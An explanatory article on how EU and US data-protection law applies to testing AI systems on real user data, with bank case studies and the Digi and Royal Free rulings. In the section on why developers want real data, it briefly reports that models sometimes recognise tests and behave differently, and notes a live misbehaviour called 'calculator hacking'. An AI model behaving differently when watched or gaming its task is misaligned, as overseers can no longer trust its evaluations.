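# Testing AI Systems on Copies of Real User Data: Data-Protection Law and the Alternatives

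## Production data, test environments and the basic rules

Developers often test an AI system on records that people supplied for another reason, such as messages to a bank's help desk, hospital notes or conversations with a chatbot. The data that a live service holds about its real users, customers or patients are called production data. Engineers usually run tests in a system separate from the live service, called a test environment. Production data that they copy into it are called a test copy. The copy makes the test realistic, but it also puts people's words in a second place, where new readers can see them, for a purpose those people probably never had in mind.

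Data-protection law limits when an organisation may test AI systems on copies of real user data. In the European Union the main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)), which covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The United States has no federal law of the same breadth, and the most important rules for testing there are the health-privacy rules under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Developers can also test with less personal data by stripping identities from records, generating artificial records (synthetic data), replaying old conversations through a new model, or bringing the model to where the data are already held. These methods differ a good deal in how much realism they lose and how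 much privacy people gain.

### Following a customer's chat through a test

Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, most of them in Brazil, uses AI agents to answer support messages. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests them. Suppose a customer writes to ask why a new card has not arrived.

Bank staff first export the conversation, along with many others, from the live service. An automated pipeline removes or masks direct identifiers and blanks out sensitive financial details. The result is pseudonymised data, which someone with separate information could still link to the customer. Three operations analysts then read the conversation and answer a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the agent's reply was concise enough. Each writes a justification, and the majority decides. The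 team assembled 2,130 labelled examples this way, in five sets of 90 to 888.

People cannot grade every conversation, so language models do the grading, calibrated against the analysts' answers. Seven models graded one of the five sets, and the team measured how closely they agreed. The grading sent masked text from customers' chats to third-party models, under data-processing agreements that forbid the vendors to train on it. The team records a failure rate for each version of the agent. When a grader flags a fault, such as a missing address check, staff trace it to one component of the agent's instructions, rewrite that component and run the evaluation again. A version that matches or beats the current one goes live for 1 to 5 per cent of customers.

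Nubank restricts access to the logs and evaluation sets by role and by time, and audits that access. Even so, one complaint about a late card is now stored in both the live system and the evaluation set, with traces in three analysts' notes and perhaps in a vendor's request log.

The British bank NatWest used real customer data less directly. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The team had no labelled chat logs, but it did have transcripts of telephone calls and the related case records. For each simulated customer, software combined the original transcript, the customer's attributes and the transaction details into instructions for a language model, which then played that customer in a new chat. The test covered around 3,000 cases. The team describes these customers as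 synthetic, and the dialogues are new, but each one is based on what a real person told the bank at a difficult time.

GPT-4.1 and the bank's own specialists graded the same conversations. They agreed on 79 to 92 per cent of verdicts about matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but on only about 60 per cent of verdicts about empathy and frustration. A bank that cares about tone will still need people to read the conversations.

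### Why developers want real data

Developers who write test questions by hand write the ones that come to mind, and these are tidier than real messages, in which customers misspell things, change the subject halfway through and leave out the one detail that matters. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, makes the fullest case for real data, using OpenAI's ChatGPT. Hand-made test suites may cover too few kinds of use. The prompts in them are often deliberately hard or hostile, so the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate among ordinary users. Models also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

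True frequencies matter most for rare faults. In live use, GPT-5.4 showed one misbehaviour, which the OpenAI team calls calculator hacking, in about 35 of every 100,000 turns. A test of 1,000 representative prompts would have had roughly a 30 per cent chance of catching at least one instance. The team used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations across four releases, all from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The rarer the fault, the more people's conversations a realistic test needs, which increases the privacy risk. Outside scrutiny is also limited, because OpenAI acknowledges that labs usually cannot share such conversations with academics or independent researchers. The most informative evidence therefore stays with the company whose model is under test.

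Nubank's results offer some support for the claim that careful tests before launch predict performance after it. Versions of its card-delivery agent that failed less often in testing also earned higher customer-satisfaction scores in live use. But the results cover only about eleven versions of one agent, and the team used the same test scores to drop unpromising candidates. The team also graded candidates on real conversations, simulated ones or both, so the correlation is good evidence for careful grading but weak evidence for using real chats in particular.

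Developers can also use production data to make a test realistic without including any real customers in it. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Dialpad, which sells customer-support software, built such a test from about 350,000 real call transcripts. A language model extracted the steps that human staff had taken. The team grouped these into 858 workflows, kept 80 after filtering and expert review, and generated 500 test scenarios with invented customers. They also simulated the 281 software tools that the agent would use, because live tools limit the number of requests and often lack an isolated test version, and an agent using them could alter real customers' data.

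The people in the finished benchmark are made up, but a model still had to process hundreds of thousands of real calls to produce it. The scenarios were realistic, but the measurement was still imprecise. Five model judges agreed only moderately on which conversations passed, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.524 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 33.8 per cent of the scenarios according to one judge and 58.6 per cent according to another. A developer whose judges disagree this much would gain more from better grading than from more transcripts.

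### Debugging, evaluating and tuning

Engineers use the word "testing" for three different activities, and the law may not treat them alike.

Debugging ordinary software means checking that a program runs correctly, such as whether a chat window displays accented letters or a database accepts a customer with no surname. The test records need the right format, but they seldom need to come from real people. A developer will usually struggle to justify using real data for this, since invented records with unusual values would expose the same faults.

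Evaluating a finished model means measuring how well it handles the cases it will meet, so both the content and the mix of the test records matter. The evaluation produces a score, and once the developer has checked it, the test copy has largely served its purpose.

Tuning a model on test results means changing the model or its instructions in response to its performance. The test records therefore influence the product even after the test copy is deleted.

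The definitions in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, help to distinguish evaluating a system from tuning it. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of these definitions, describes training data in point 29 as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numerical weights that an algorithm adjusts to improve the model's answers. Validation data, in point 30, are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", which covers settings that a person chooses, such as how long training runs. This is partly meant to prevent overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Testing data, in point 32, are used for an "independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before it reaches the market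 or goes into service.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left these three definitions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The definitions do not authorise any use of data by themselves, so calling its chats "testing data" does not give a bank permission to copy them. Under Article 2(8), most testing before release falls outside the Act, but developers must still obey other EU law, and Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force with limited exceptions.

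Data count as testing data under point 32 only if the evaluation they provide is independent. Suppose a bank sets aside 1,000 chats and its assistant fails on 120 of them. If the team records a failure rate of 12 per cent and stops, the chats are testing data. If the team keeps rewriting the assistant's instructions and rerunning the same chats until only 40 fail, the new figure of 4 per cent is not an independent estimate, because the team wrote the instructions to fix those failures. The chats have then served as validation data. If the team goes on to write correct answers for the 120 failed chats and adjusts the model's weights to reproduce them, those chats are training data as point 29 defines it, even if the team still labels them test data.

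Nubank's procedure includes both kinds of use. For the model judges, the team split its labelled examples into 40 per cent for training, 30 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing, and reported accuracy only on the test portion. It evaluates the agent itself in order to revise the agent's instructions. NatWest's team avoided training or fine-tuning the underlying models, partly to reduce data risks, but it also used the grading to tune its prompts continuously.

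Whether rewriting a prompt amounts to training is debatable. A prompt is ordinary text, so a bank can read it and delete any customer's details, but it can't readily remove them from a model's weights. Weights also pose a greater risk to customers, because models sometimes memorise passages of their training text. On the other hand, Nubank improved its judges' instructions with GEPA, a program in which one model criticises errors and proposes new wording until the score rises, and that is close to training. Either way, the bank has used the chat to improve its product, so a notice that mentions only "testing" would be incomplete.

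### The basic rules in Europe and the United States

Brazilian law governs most of Nubank's chats. A bank in the EU that followed the same steps would come under the GDPR, and the United Kingdom keeps its own close version. The principles in Article 5 are the place to begin; Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, treats compliance with them as an organisation's first step. Article 5(1) contains six:

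- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: an organisation must have a valid legal reason for using personal data, treat people fairly and be open with them about the use.
- Purpose limitation: an organisation that collected data for stated purposes may not go on to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
- Data minimisation: it may use only the data that the purpose requires.
- Accuracy: it must keep the data correct and, where necessary, current.
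- Storage limitation: it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it must protect the data against unauthorised use, loss and damage.

Article 5(2) adds accountability, under which the organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the rest.

This burden falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) summarises draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. Under those guidelines, only the controller may decide which data to use, whose data, for how long and who may see them, while a processor may choose practical matters such as hardware, software and security measures. In a test like Nubank's, the bank would therefore be the controller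 and the company supplying the model judges would normally be a processor. That company could choose its servers, but it could not decide to keep the chats for another year.

It also could not use them to improve its own models on its own initiative. Hunton Andrews Kurth, another law firm, explains in *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller and Processor* that a processor infringes the GDPR if it goes beyond its instructions and starts setting its own purposes. A software vendor that hosts calls for its business clients is typically their processor, so if it uses those calls to compare models for its own products, it needs to ask whose purpose that serves. Dialpad's benchmark would raise this question in Europe, and the answer would depend on its contracts and on who made which decisions.

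Every use of personal data also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1) (official text on EUR-Lex): consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The last lets an organisation use data for its own or another party's interests unless the person's interests or rights override them. Sensitive data, such as health information, also need an exception under Article 9.

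The EU may soon add a rule on AI to this part of the law. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on a reform (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to the German site KIberblick, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would expressly allow organisations to rely on legitimate interests when they use personal data to develop or operate an AI system. The European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027.

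HIPAA, by contrast, applies depending on who holds the data. According to *Covered Entities*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services, the rules bind health plans, healthcare clearinghouses (firms that convert health data into standard formats) and any care provider, such as a doctor, clinic or pharmacy, that conducts certain standard transactions electronically. They also bind business associates, the outside firms that help these organisations with their healthcare functions and must sign a written contract to protect the information. No one else has to comply. A software company that tests a note-taking model on a hospital's records, on the hospital's behalf, would ordinarily be a business associate. A company that runs a general chatbot is not bound by HIPAA merely because a user describes an illness to it, even if the hospital's file contains the same words.

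## Whether testing is compatible with the purpose of collection

People give a company their details for a particular purpose, such as opening an account or reporting a broken router, and few expect the company to copy those details into a test environment. The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR bars new uses only if they are incompatible with the original purpose, so most disputes about test copies concern whether testing is close enough to that purpose.

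The leading ruling is *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (C-77/21, 2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice considered a test database that a telecoms firm had forgotten to delete. The Court accepted that testing could be compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, but held that the firm could not keep the copy longer than it needed for testing and correcting errors. In 2017, the UK regulator had taken a much harsher view of a London hospital trust that gave Google DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app. Most AI tests fall somewhere between these two cases.

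### The five factors

A controller does not need to assess compatibility if the test serves the same purpose as the original collection, if the people concerned have consented to the test, or if a suitable EU or national law provides for it. A company might therefore try to include testing as a purpose in its privacy notice from the start. The CJEU expects controllers to identify their purposes no later than the time of collection and to state them clearly.

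*Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (WP203) explains how clearly an organisation must state its purpose for collecting data. The opinion comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. It gives "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail. If a bank's notice says only that it uses chats "to improve our services", that purpose is probably too vague as well.

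In all other cases the controller must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4), which lists five factors:

- any link between the purposes of collection and the new purpose;
- the context of collection, particularly the relationship between the people and the controller;
- the nature of the data, particularly whether they include special categories or concern criminal convictions and offences;
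- the possible consequences of the new use for the people in the data;
- the existence of appropriate safeguards, which may include encryption or pseudonymisation.

The list is open, so a controller may have to consider other factors. It closely follows WP203, which the regulators wrote under the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. Under WP203, a new use is harder to call compatible the further its purpose is from the original one and the more it would surprise people. Strong safeguards can make up for some weakness on other factors. Weighing the factors doesn't produce a score, and two careful lawyers can disagree about whether the same test is compatible.

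### Digi's test database

Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, created a test database in April 2018 after a technical failure affected one of its servers. It copied the personal data of about a third of its private customers into the database, ran its tests and corrected the errors, but did not delete the copy.

On 23 September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi about a security hole that had given the hacker access to data on around 322,000 people, and sent one line from Digi's test database as proof. Digi closed the hole, deleted the test database and reported the breach to the Hungarian data-protection authority on 25 September. In May 2020 the authority fined Digi HUF 100 million (about EUR 248,000). It found that Digi had breached purpose limitation and storage limitation by keeping a large amount of identifiable data for nearly 18 months for no purpose.

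Digi challenged the decision. The Budapest court hearing the case was unsure whether copying data from one internal database to another changed the purpose at all, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU first held that recording and storing personal data in a new database is "further processing", because the term covers anything a controller does with the data after first collecting them, whatever the reason (paragraphs 29 to 31). Making a test copy therefore has legal consequences for a developer even if the data never leave the company.

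Digi argued that it had made the database to keep customers' data accessible until it had corrected the errors, so the purpose was unchanged and no compatibility question arose. The authority answered that running tests and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU does not find facts in this kind of case, so it relied on the Budapest court's description, which matched the authority's. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that testing is always a separate purpose, but it does mean that a company will struggle to avoid the compatibility test by describing its testing as part of the service.

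According to the judges, the five factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purposes and the new use, and they keep that use within customers' legitimate expectations (paragraph 36). The factors also balance predictability for the people whose data is held against some flexibility for the controller in managing that data (paragraph 37).

Digi's testing fared well under this standard (paragraph 44). Customers had given their data so that Digi could conclude and perform their subscription contracts. Errors in the subscriber database could damage the promised service, so fixing them was specifically linked to performing the contracts. Such repairs would not surprise customers. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing itself had harmed subscribers or that safeguards were missing.

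The Court left the final decision to the Budapest judges, who had to establish the actual purposes, check whether they were compatible, and verify the points about sensitivity, harm and safeguards. Paragraph 44 is therefore strong guidance on one set of facts but not a general permission to test.

### The forgotten copy

The CJEU was much firmer about storage. The principles in Article 5 apply cumulatively, so a copy that satisfies purpose limitation must still satisfy storage limitation. Processing that was lawful at the start can become unlawful over time, and the controller must be able to show that it still needs the data.

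The Budapest court had also asked how long a controller may keep such a copy. The CJEU held that a controller may keep it only for as long as it needs to run the tests and correct the errors, even though Digi needed the original data for as long as its customers' contracts lasted. Digi argued that it had failed to delete the database through an oversight, but the judges held that this was not relevant (paragraphs 60 to 62).

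The case then returned to Hungary, as Halász recounts in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. In March 2023 the Budapest court accepted that testing was a separate purpose but found it compatible with the original one because it was closely linked to the subscription contracts. The court found the long storage unlawful. It annulled the finding on purpose limitation and the amount of the fine, and sent the case back to the authority. Hungary's supreme court, the Curia, declined to hear Digi's further appeal. On 22 June 2023 the authority set a new fine of HUF 80 million, only 20 per cent less than the original, mostly because Digi had kept a copy it did not need and had secured it poorly.

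The Hungarian outcome deserves some caution because the Budapest court reportedly said that meeting even one of the five factors may be enough for compatibility. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires controllers to consider all five. If one factor were enough, a company could encrypt a copy of its customers' data and use it for almost anything.

Digi's safeguards also look worse now than they did when the Court of Justice considered the case. When the authority set the new fine, it relied on Digi's inadequate encryption, its lack of security testing, and a vulnerability that Digi could have repaired and that had been public knowledge for nine years. These facts might have counted against compatibility under the fifth factor, but the Budapest court still upheld the testing as compatible. Another court might count a developer's poor protection of a test copy against compatibility.

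### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust agreed to share patient data with Google so that DeepMind, Google's AI company, could develop an app called Streams. The app was meant to help clinicians spot and treat acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The Court of Appeal set out the facts in *Prismall v Google* (2024), which ended a later lawsuit. The trust transferred identifiable records on about 1.6 million people in October 2015 and kept up a live feed for nearly two years. Some of these people had never been treated at the trust, because the records included blood tests that its laboratories had processed for family doctors. The trust didn't ask patients for consent, and none of them knew about the transfer.

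DeepMind designed the app using synthetic data, then used real records to test its safety and effectiveness. Google's witness said the tests used data from 200 to 300 patients. The claimant's lawyer argued that they used data from all 1.6 million, relying on a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. The judges did not need to settle the point. If Google's figure is right, the testers used the records of fewer than one in 5,000 of the patients whose data the trust handed over.

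The trust defended the transfer as direct care. Under English confidentiality law, patients are presumed to agree that the people treating them may share their records for that treatment, and the trust argued that this implied consent covered an app for clinicians. Dame Fiona Caldicott, who advised the health service on confidentiality as National Data Guardian, rejected the argument. She pointed out to the ICO that only a prototype existed, that it had been tested on a small scale, and that no clinician had yet used it to treat anyone (National Data Guardian, 2016).

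She returned to the point in a February 2017 letter to the trust, quoted in ITPro's *Data guardian criticises DeepMind data sharing with NHS*. Streams was still being tested, she wrote, so clinicians could not rely on it, and the data had been transferred mainly for testing, with any help to patients secondary. She concluded that such sharing "would not have been within the reasonable expectation of patients".

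The ICO agreed in findings published on 3 July 2017. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, which applied before the GDPR, and had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said patients would not have reasonably expected this use. Her letter to the trust, which Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* summarises, gave the example of an emergency department patient, who would not expect an outside company to use their record to test a new app.

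In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, Denham added that the trust had not persuaded her that it needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. The trust had carried out a privacy impact assessment, but only after DeepMind had the data. The ICO did not fine the trust, but asked it to establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trials, complete a privacy impact assessment and commission an independent audit.

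The audit, by the law firm Linklaters, reopened the argument in May 2018. It concluded that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence, because testing the app could count as part of direct care. The auditors judged confidentiality by the clinician's conscience. Caldicott replied in *Data driven innovation and meeting patients’ reasonable expectations about data use* that the patient's perspective matters most. She acknowledged that she had no power to rule on the common law, and no court resolved the disagreement. The ICO closed the case in July 2019, after the trust had completed the actions the ICO had asked for.

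The GDPR supports Caldicott's position on this question. Recital 50, which explains the compatibility test, refers to the reasonable expectations of the people in the data, based on their relationship with the controller. A sincere belief among the controller's staff that testing serves patients or customers does not settle whether the test is compatible.

The two cases are not perfectly comparable. The ICO applied an older statute and concentrated on legal basis, transparency and proportionality, without working through the five factors. The Royal Free could also reasonably argue that a hospital should not use an untested kidney alert on patients, and Streams went live at the trust in February 2017, so some people in the test data may later have benefited from it. But Digi was repairing records on which its customers' existing service depended, whereas the Royal Free used the records of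 patients who had come in for things like broken legs and blood tests to help an outside company build something new. The Royal Free's records also contained health data, which the CJEU could assume Digi's database did not.

### How the patients' lawsuit ended

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. He dropped his first claim, under data-protection law, after the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that each person had to prove individual damage to win compensation under the 1998 Act. He then sued for misuse of private information, a separate wrong in English law.

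English procedure allows one person to represent a group only if everyone in it has "the same interest" in the claim. Both sides agreed that each of the 1.6 million therefore needed a realistic prospect of winning. The courts had to consider the weakest claimant, someone who had attended a hospital once, for nothing sensitive, whose record contained little or no information about the reason, who had suffered no distress, and who had already published the same details, perhaps on social media. Such a person would have no reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. The High Court threw out the claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Prismall's appeal on 11 December 2024.

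The ruling doesn't vindicate the test. The judges noted that both sides accepted that individual patients might still sue and win, subject to time limits. They also criticised Google for relying on press interviews that two patients, one of them Prismall, had given for public-spirited reasons. But they said one person will always struggle to sue for a whole group in this way, because expectations of privacy vary with each person's circumstances. So in England, people whose data is in a large test copy have little chance of compensation as a group, and their protection depends mainly on the regulator.

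This does not mean that the patients suffered no consequences. A claim for damages must meet a threshold of seriousness, whereas the fourth factor in Article 6(4) refers only to "possible consequences". A company has to consider these before it copies any data, and one of them is that more people will hold it.

### A fraud model for the same customers

Suppose a bank wants to replace the model that flags suspicious card payments. It runs the new version over last year's payments and compares its flags with the frauds staff later confirmed. This is probably the common AI test closest to Digi's.

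Testing the model is closely linked to the purpose of collection, because customers gave the bank their data so that it could run their accounts safely. A faulty model would either let thieves through or block honest customers at the till. The model will protect the same people whose data is in the test copy, and most of them would be more surprised to learn that the bank had not tested it than that it had. If the bank collected the payment data partly to detect fraud and said so, it could even argue that the purpose has not changed. But a similar argument failed for Digi, which suggests that the bank should prepare the compatibility assessment anyway.

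The nature of the data makes compatibility harder to show. A year of card payments can show that a customer paid a pharmacy, a church or a political party. A label recording that staff suspected a customer of fraud may also count as data about criminal offences, which Article 6(4) specifically mentions. The consequences for customers depend on what the bank does with the results. If it only counts how many frauds the new model catches, the test affects no individual customer. But if the new model flags an old payment that its predecessor missed, and staff then freeze that customer's card, the bank is using a model it has not finished testing to investigate the customer.

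Digi's reasoning is a poor fit for this test because the bank's testing has no fixed end. Digi had a particular fault to correct, and its purpose ended once it had done so. A bank releases new fraud models indefinitely and wants to run each of them on the same payments to compare the scores. The CJEU tied the storage period to the testing, so the bank may not keep the copy merely because the customers still have accounts. It would have to define each test, decide when it ends and justify reusing the same records for the next one. Fraud also changes quickly, so old payments soon become less useful as test data, which makes a long storage period harder to defend.

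### A general chatbot and the help desk's old chats

Suppose a telecoms firm tests a general chatbot on messages that customers sent to its help desk. Whether the test is compatible with the purpose for which the firm collected the messages depends on what the chatbot is for.

If the firm plans to use the new tool on the same help desk, the link to the original purpose is fairly close. Customers wrote in to get help, and the firm is checking whether the tool can give it. The link is still looser than in *Digi*, because the customer whose chat was copied had their problem settled months ago, and the test benefits later customers instead. Many people expect a company to review a sample of its support conversations for quality, but fewer expect it to send them to another company's model, as Nubank did with masked chats when it used outside models for grading.

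If the firm instead wants to build a general assistant that also helps with homework and holiday plans, that project has almost no link to handling a customer's complaint about a bill. Calling both activities "improving our AI" would not create a specific and logical link between them.

The data in both versions also differs from the data in *Digi*. A subscriber database has fixed fields, so an engineer can see what it contains before copying it, whereas people can write anything in a chat box. They explain that they missed a payment because of chemotherapy, or that they need a new number because of a violent former partner. The CJEU noted that nothing in the case papers suggested sensitive data, but a firm with 100,000 free-text conversations can be nearly certain that some contain it. If the chats include health information, the firm will also need an exception under Article 9.

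Safeguards such as masking names and account numbers, using a small sample, and barring outside vendors from keeping the text would reduce the consequences for customers. They could well make testing compatible for a support tool. They probably could not for the general assistant, because masking a complaint about a bill makes its reuse safer but no less surprising. They probably could not make tuning compatible either, because a firm that adjusts a model's weights on the chats takes the data beyond the measuring and fixing that the CJEU had in mind, and it may be unable to undo the use later.

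A company that offers a general chatbot has a better case when it tests a new version on conversations with the old one, because its users have a direct relationship with it and the test concerns the product they use. But those conversations cover almost every subject that people discuss, including their health and their marriages, so the third factor weighs more heavily against the company than it would against a help desk. OpenAI limited its replays of past ChatGPT conversations to users who had allowed it to use their data for improving its models. The compatibility test does not apply if such a permission is valid consent under the GDPR, but a default setting that a user never changed is not consent, so a company relying on one must still apply the five factors.

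### A product meant for other clients

The hardest case to justify, and a common one in business software, is a supplier testing its own product on a customer's data. For example, a supplier that hosts telephone calls for a furniture retailer may want to test a new assistant on the transcripts before selling it to insurers. By using the calls for its own product, the supplier acts as a controller, not merely as the retailer's processor.

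None of the facts that helped Digi are present here. A person who called about a late sofa does not benefit from a better insurance assistant. The caller has a relationship with the retailer and has probably never heard of the supplier. Recital 50 ties expectations to the relationship with the controller, so it is difficult to see what the caller could reasonably expect from a company whose name they don't know. Callers also cannot object to how the supplier uses their words if they don't know it has them. Pseudonymising the transcripts would lower the risk, but it would not create a link between the call about the sofa and the insurance assistant.

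The retailer's permission is not enough, because the callers are not party to a contract that lets the supplier reuse their calls. The retailer would also have to consider whether handing over the calls for this purpose is compatible with the reason it recorded them.

The Royal Free case shows how easily the line between controller and processor can blur. According to DeepMind (2017), the ICO's undertaking recognised that the trust remained in control of the data and DeepMind was only a processor. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* likewise describes a controller using a processor's services. Yet the agreement entitled Google and DeepMind to use the records beyond direct care, including to develop capabilities that might help them commercially. The Court of Appeal went further and referred to Google using patient data for its own commercial purposes,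 although it was ruling on whether the claim could proceed and had not tried the facts. Both descriptions can be partly right if DeepMind acted as a processor when testing the trust's app but would not have done so when exercising the wider rights.

A supplier can stay much closer to *Digi* by testing on each client's data only for that client. If the retailer asks the supplier to check a new version on the retailer's own calls before switching to it, the purpose, the controller and the affected customers all stay the same. But the supplier can't use one client's data to learn how the product might work for another, and new clients, who have no calls on file, get a less thoroughly tested product.

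### Whether an evaluation counts as statistics

A developer whose test fails the five factors may still argue that it serves a statistical purpose. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for scientific research or statistical purposes does not count as incompatible if the controller applies the safeguards in Article 89(1), such as data minimisation. An evaluation turns thousands of records into a failure rate, which looks much like a statistic. Storage limitation is also looser for statistical purposes, so the developer could keep the data longer if this argument succeeded.

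The argument that testing is a statistical purpose has some support. WP203 accepts that statistical purposes can be commercial, and mentions market research. It also requires "functional separation", meaning that nobody may use the data to make decisions about the individuals in them. Recital 162 of the GDPR similarly requires the result to be aggregate data, and bars the use of either the result or the personal data to support measures or decisions about a particular person. A bank that records a failure rate of 12 per cent and deletes the chats might meet this condition.

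Almost any software test produces a number. If that were enough to qualify for the exception for statistical purposes, the CJEU would not have needed to analyse in Digi whether the testing was linked to the original purpose and within customers' expectations. The court quoted the exception in its account of the law but did not use it. The argument for the exception is also weaker when a developer goes beyond measuring. A team that reads individual failures to rewrite a prompt, or trains a model on corrected answers, is using particular people's conversations to build a product, and the failure rate is only a by-product. The exception is a reasonable fallback argument for a pure evaluation on a small, masked sample, but a company that relied on it alone to copy a help desk's entire archive would be taking a considerable legal risk.

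## Legal grounds for testing and the special rules for sensitive data

Lawyers disagree about whether testing that is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for still needs its own legal ground, one of the six in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Testing on special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnicity, also requires an exception under Article 9.

### Whether a compatible test needs its own ground

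According to recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible new use requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection" of the data. On this reading, a telecoms firm that collected subscribers' details to perform their contracts could rely on the same ground to test its software on those details. But in *Digi* the CJEU wrote that all processing of personal data, which includes making a test copy, must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6 (paragraph 49).

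One way to reconcile the two is to say that the original ground still covers the compatible use, so the test satisfies Article 6. This works badly for contract and consent. The contract ground covers only what is necessary to perform the contract, and testing a new chatbot is not necessary to supply a customer with broadband. Consent covers only the purposes that the person agreed to. This reading would use the recital to stretch both grounds beyond their wording, but a recital can only help a court interpret an article, not override it. WP203, the regulators' 2013 opinion, also treated compatibility and legal ground as separate requirements, both of which a controller must meet.

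However, the legislature adopted recital 50 after WP203, and the recital's sentence that compatible uses need no separate legal ground would have no effect if every such use needed a fresh one. Paragraph 49 of the Digi judgment does not settle the question either, because the Budapest court had asked about purpose and storage, not about Digi's legal ground.

The answer affects the rights of the people in the data. Article 21(1) lets a person object to processing only if it rests on legitimate interests or a public task, so the telecoms firm's subscribers have no right to object to the test if the firm relies on the old contract ground. If it relies on legitimate interests, it must name the interest in its privacy notice, weigh it against the subscribers' interests and deal with their objections. A controller that wants to be safe should therefore choose a ground for the test and write down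 why it applies. Under either reading, Article 13(3) requires the controller to tell people about the new purpose before the test begins.

### Consent and contract

Consent is an awkward ground for testing. It must be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. A bank that wants to test on last year's chats would have to write to last year's customers, most of whom would probably not reply. Those who did might differ from the rest. If customers who had quarrelled with the bank were the least likely to agree, for example, the sample would be lawful but would under-represent the conversations the bank most needs to check.

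Customers can also withdraw consent, so the bank must keep some link between the masked text and each customer to be able to find and remove their chats from a test copy. Consent works poorly where people cannot easily refuse, as when an employer asks employees to let it test a tool on their emails.

In guidelines from 2019, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said the contract ground would generally not cover improving a service or developing new functions within it, because a company can usually perform the contract without doing either. A repair like Digi's comes closer to qualifying, since errors in a subscriber database can interrupt the service that customers have paid for, but a firm choosing between two chatbots can't make that argument.

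Public bodies may be able to rely on a public task if the law that gives them the task is broad enough to include testing. Most private developers can rely only on legitimate interests.

### The legitimate-interests assessment

The European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator, explains how the legitimate interests ground applies to AI. A controller must identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that people's interests and rights do not override it. A telecoms firm relying on this ground to test a support assistant on 5,000 old help-desk chats would have to meet all three requirements.

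A legitimate interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users and detecting fraudulent behaviour. An interest stated as "to find out whether the new assistant gives wrong billing advice more often than the old one" would qualify, but "to explore opportunities in AI" is probably too vague to assess.

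Necessity is harder to show. The firm must ask whether the test will serve the interest and whether a less intrusive method would serve it equally well. Copying 5,000 real chats is not necessary if 500 of them, or a set of invented chats, would reveal the same billing errors. The five factors of Article 6(4) include no direct equivalent of this step, so a test can be compatible with the original purpose and still fail the necessity requirement.

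In the balancing step, the firm weighs its interest against the effects on its customers. The EDPB gives particular weight to what people could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the firm, the nature of the service, and how and where the firm obtained the data. A sentence in a privacy notice is not enough by itself to create that expectation. The firm can strengthen its case with safeguards beyond those the GDPR requires, such as leaving time between telling people and using their data, and letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. Opt-outs are much easier to honour in an evaluation than in training, because the firm need only delete the person's chats from the test set.

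In its 2023 ruling on Meta's dispute with the German competition authority, the CJEU accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest. It doubted, however, that this interest could override the rights of Facebook's users, given the scale of the processing, its impact on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. Meta was combining data from across the web, so testing on a masked sample of one firm's own chats is much easier to justify. The firm would still have to weigh its interest in improving the service against its users' rights.

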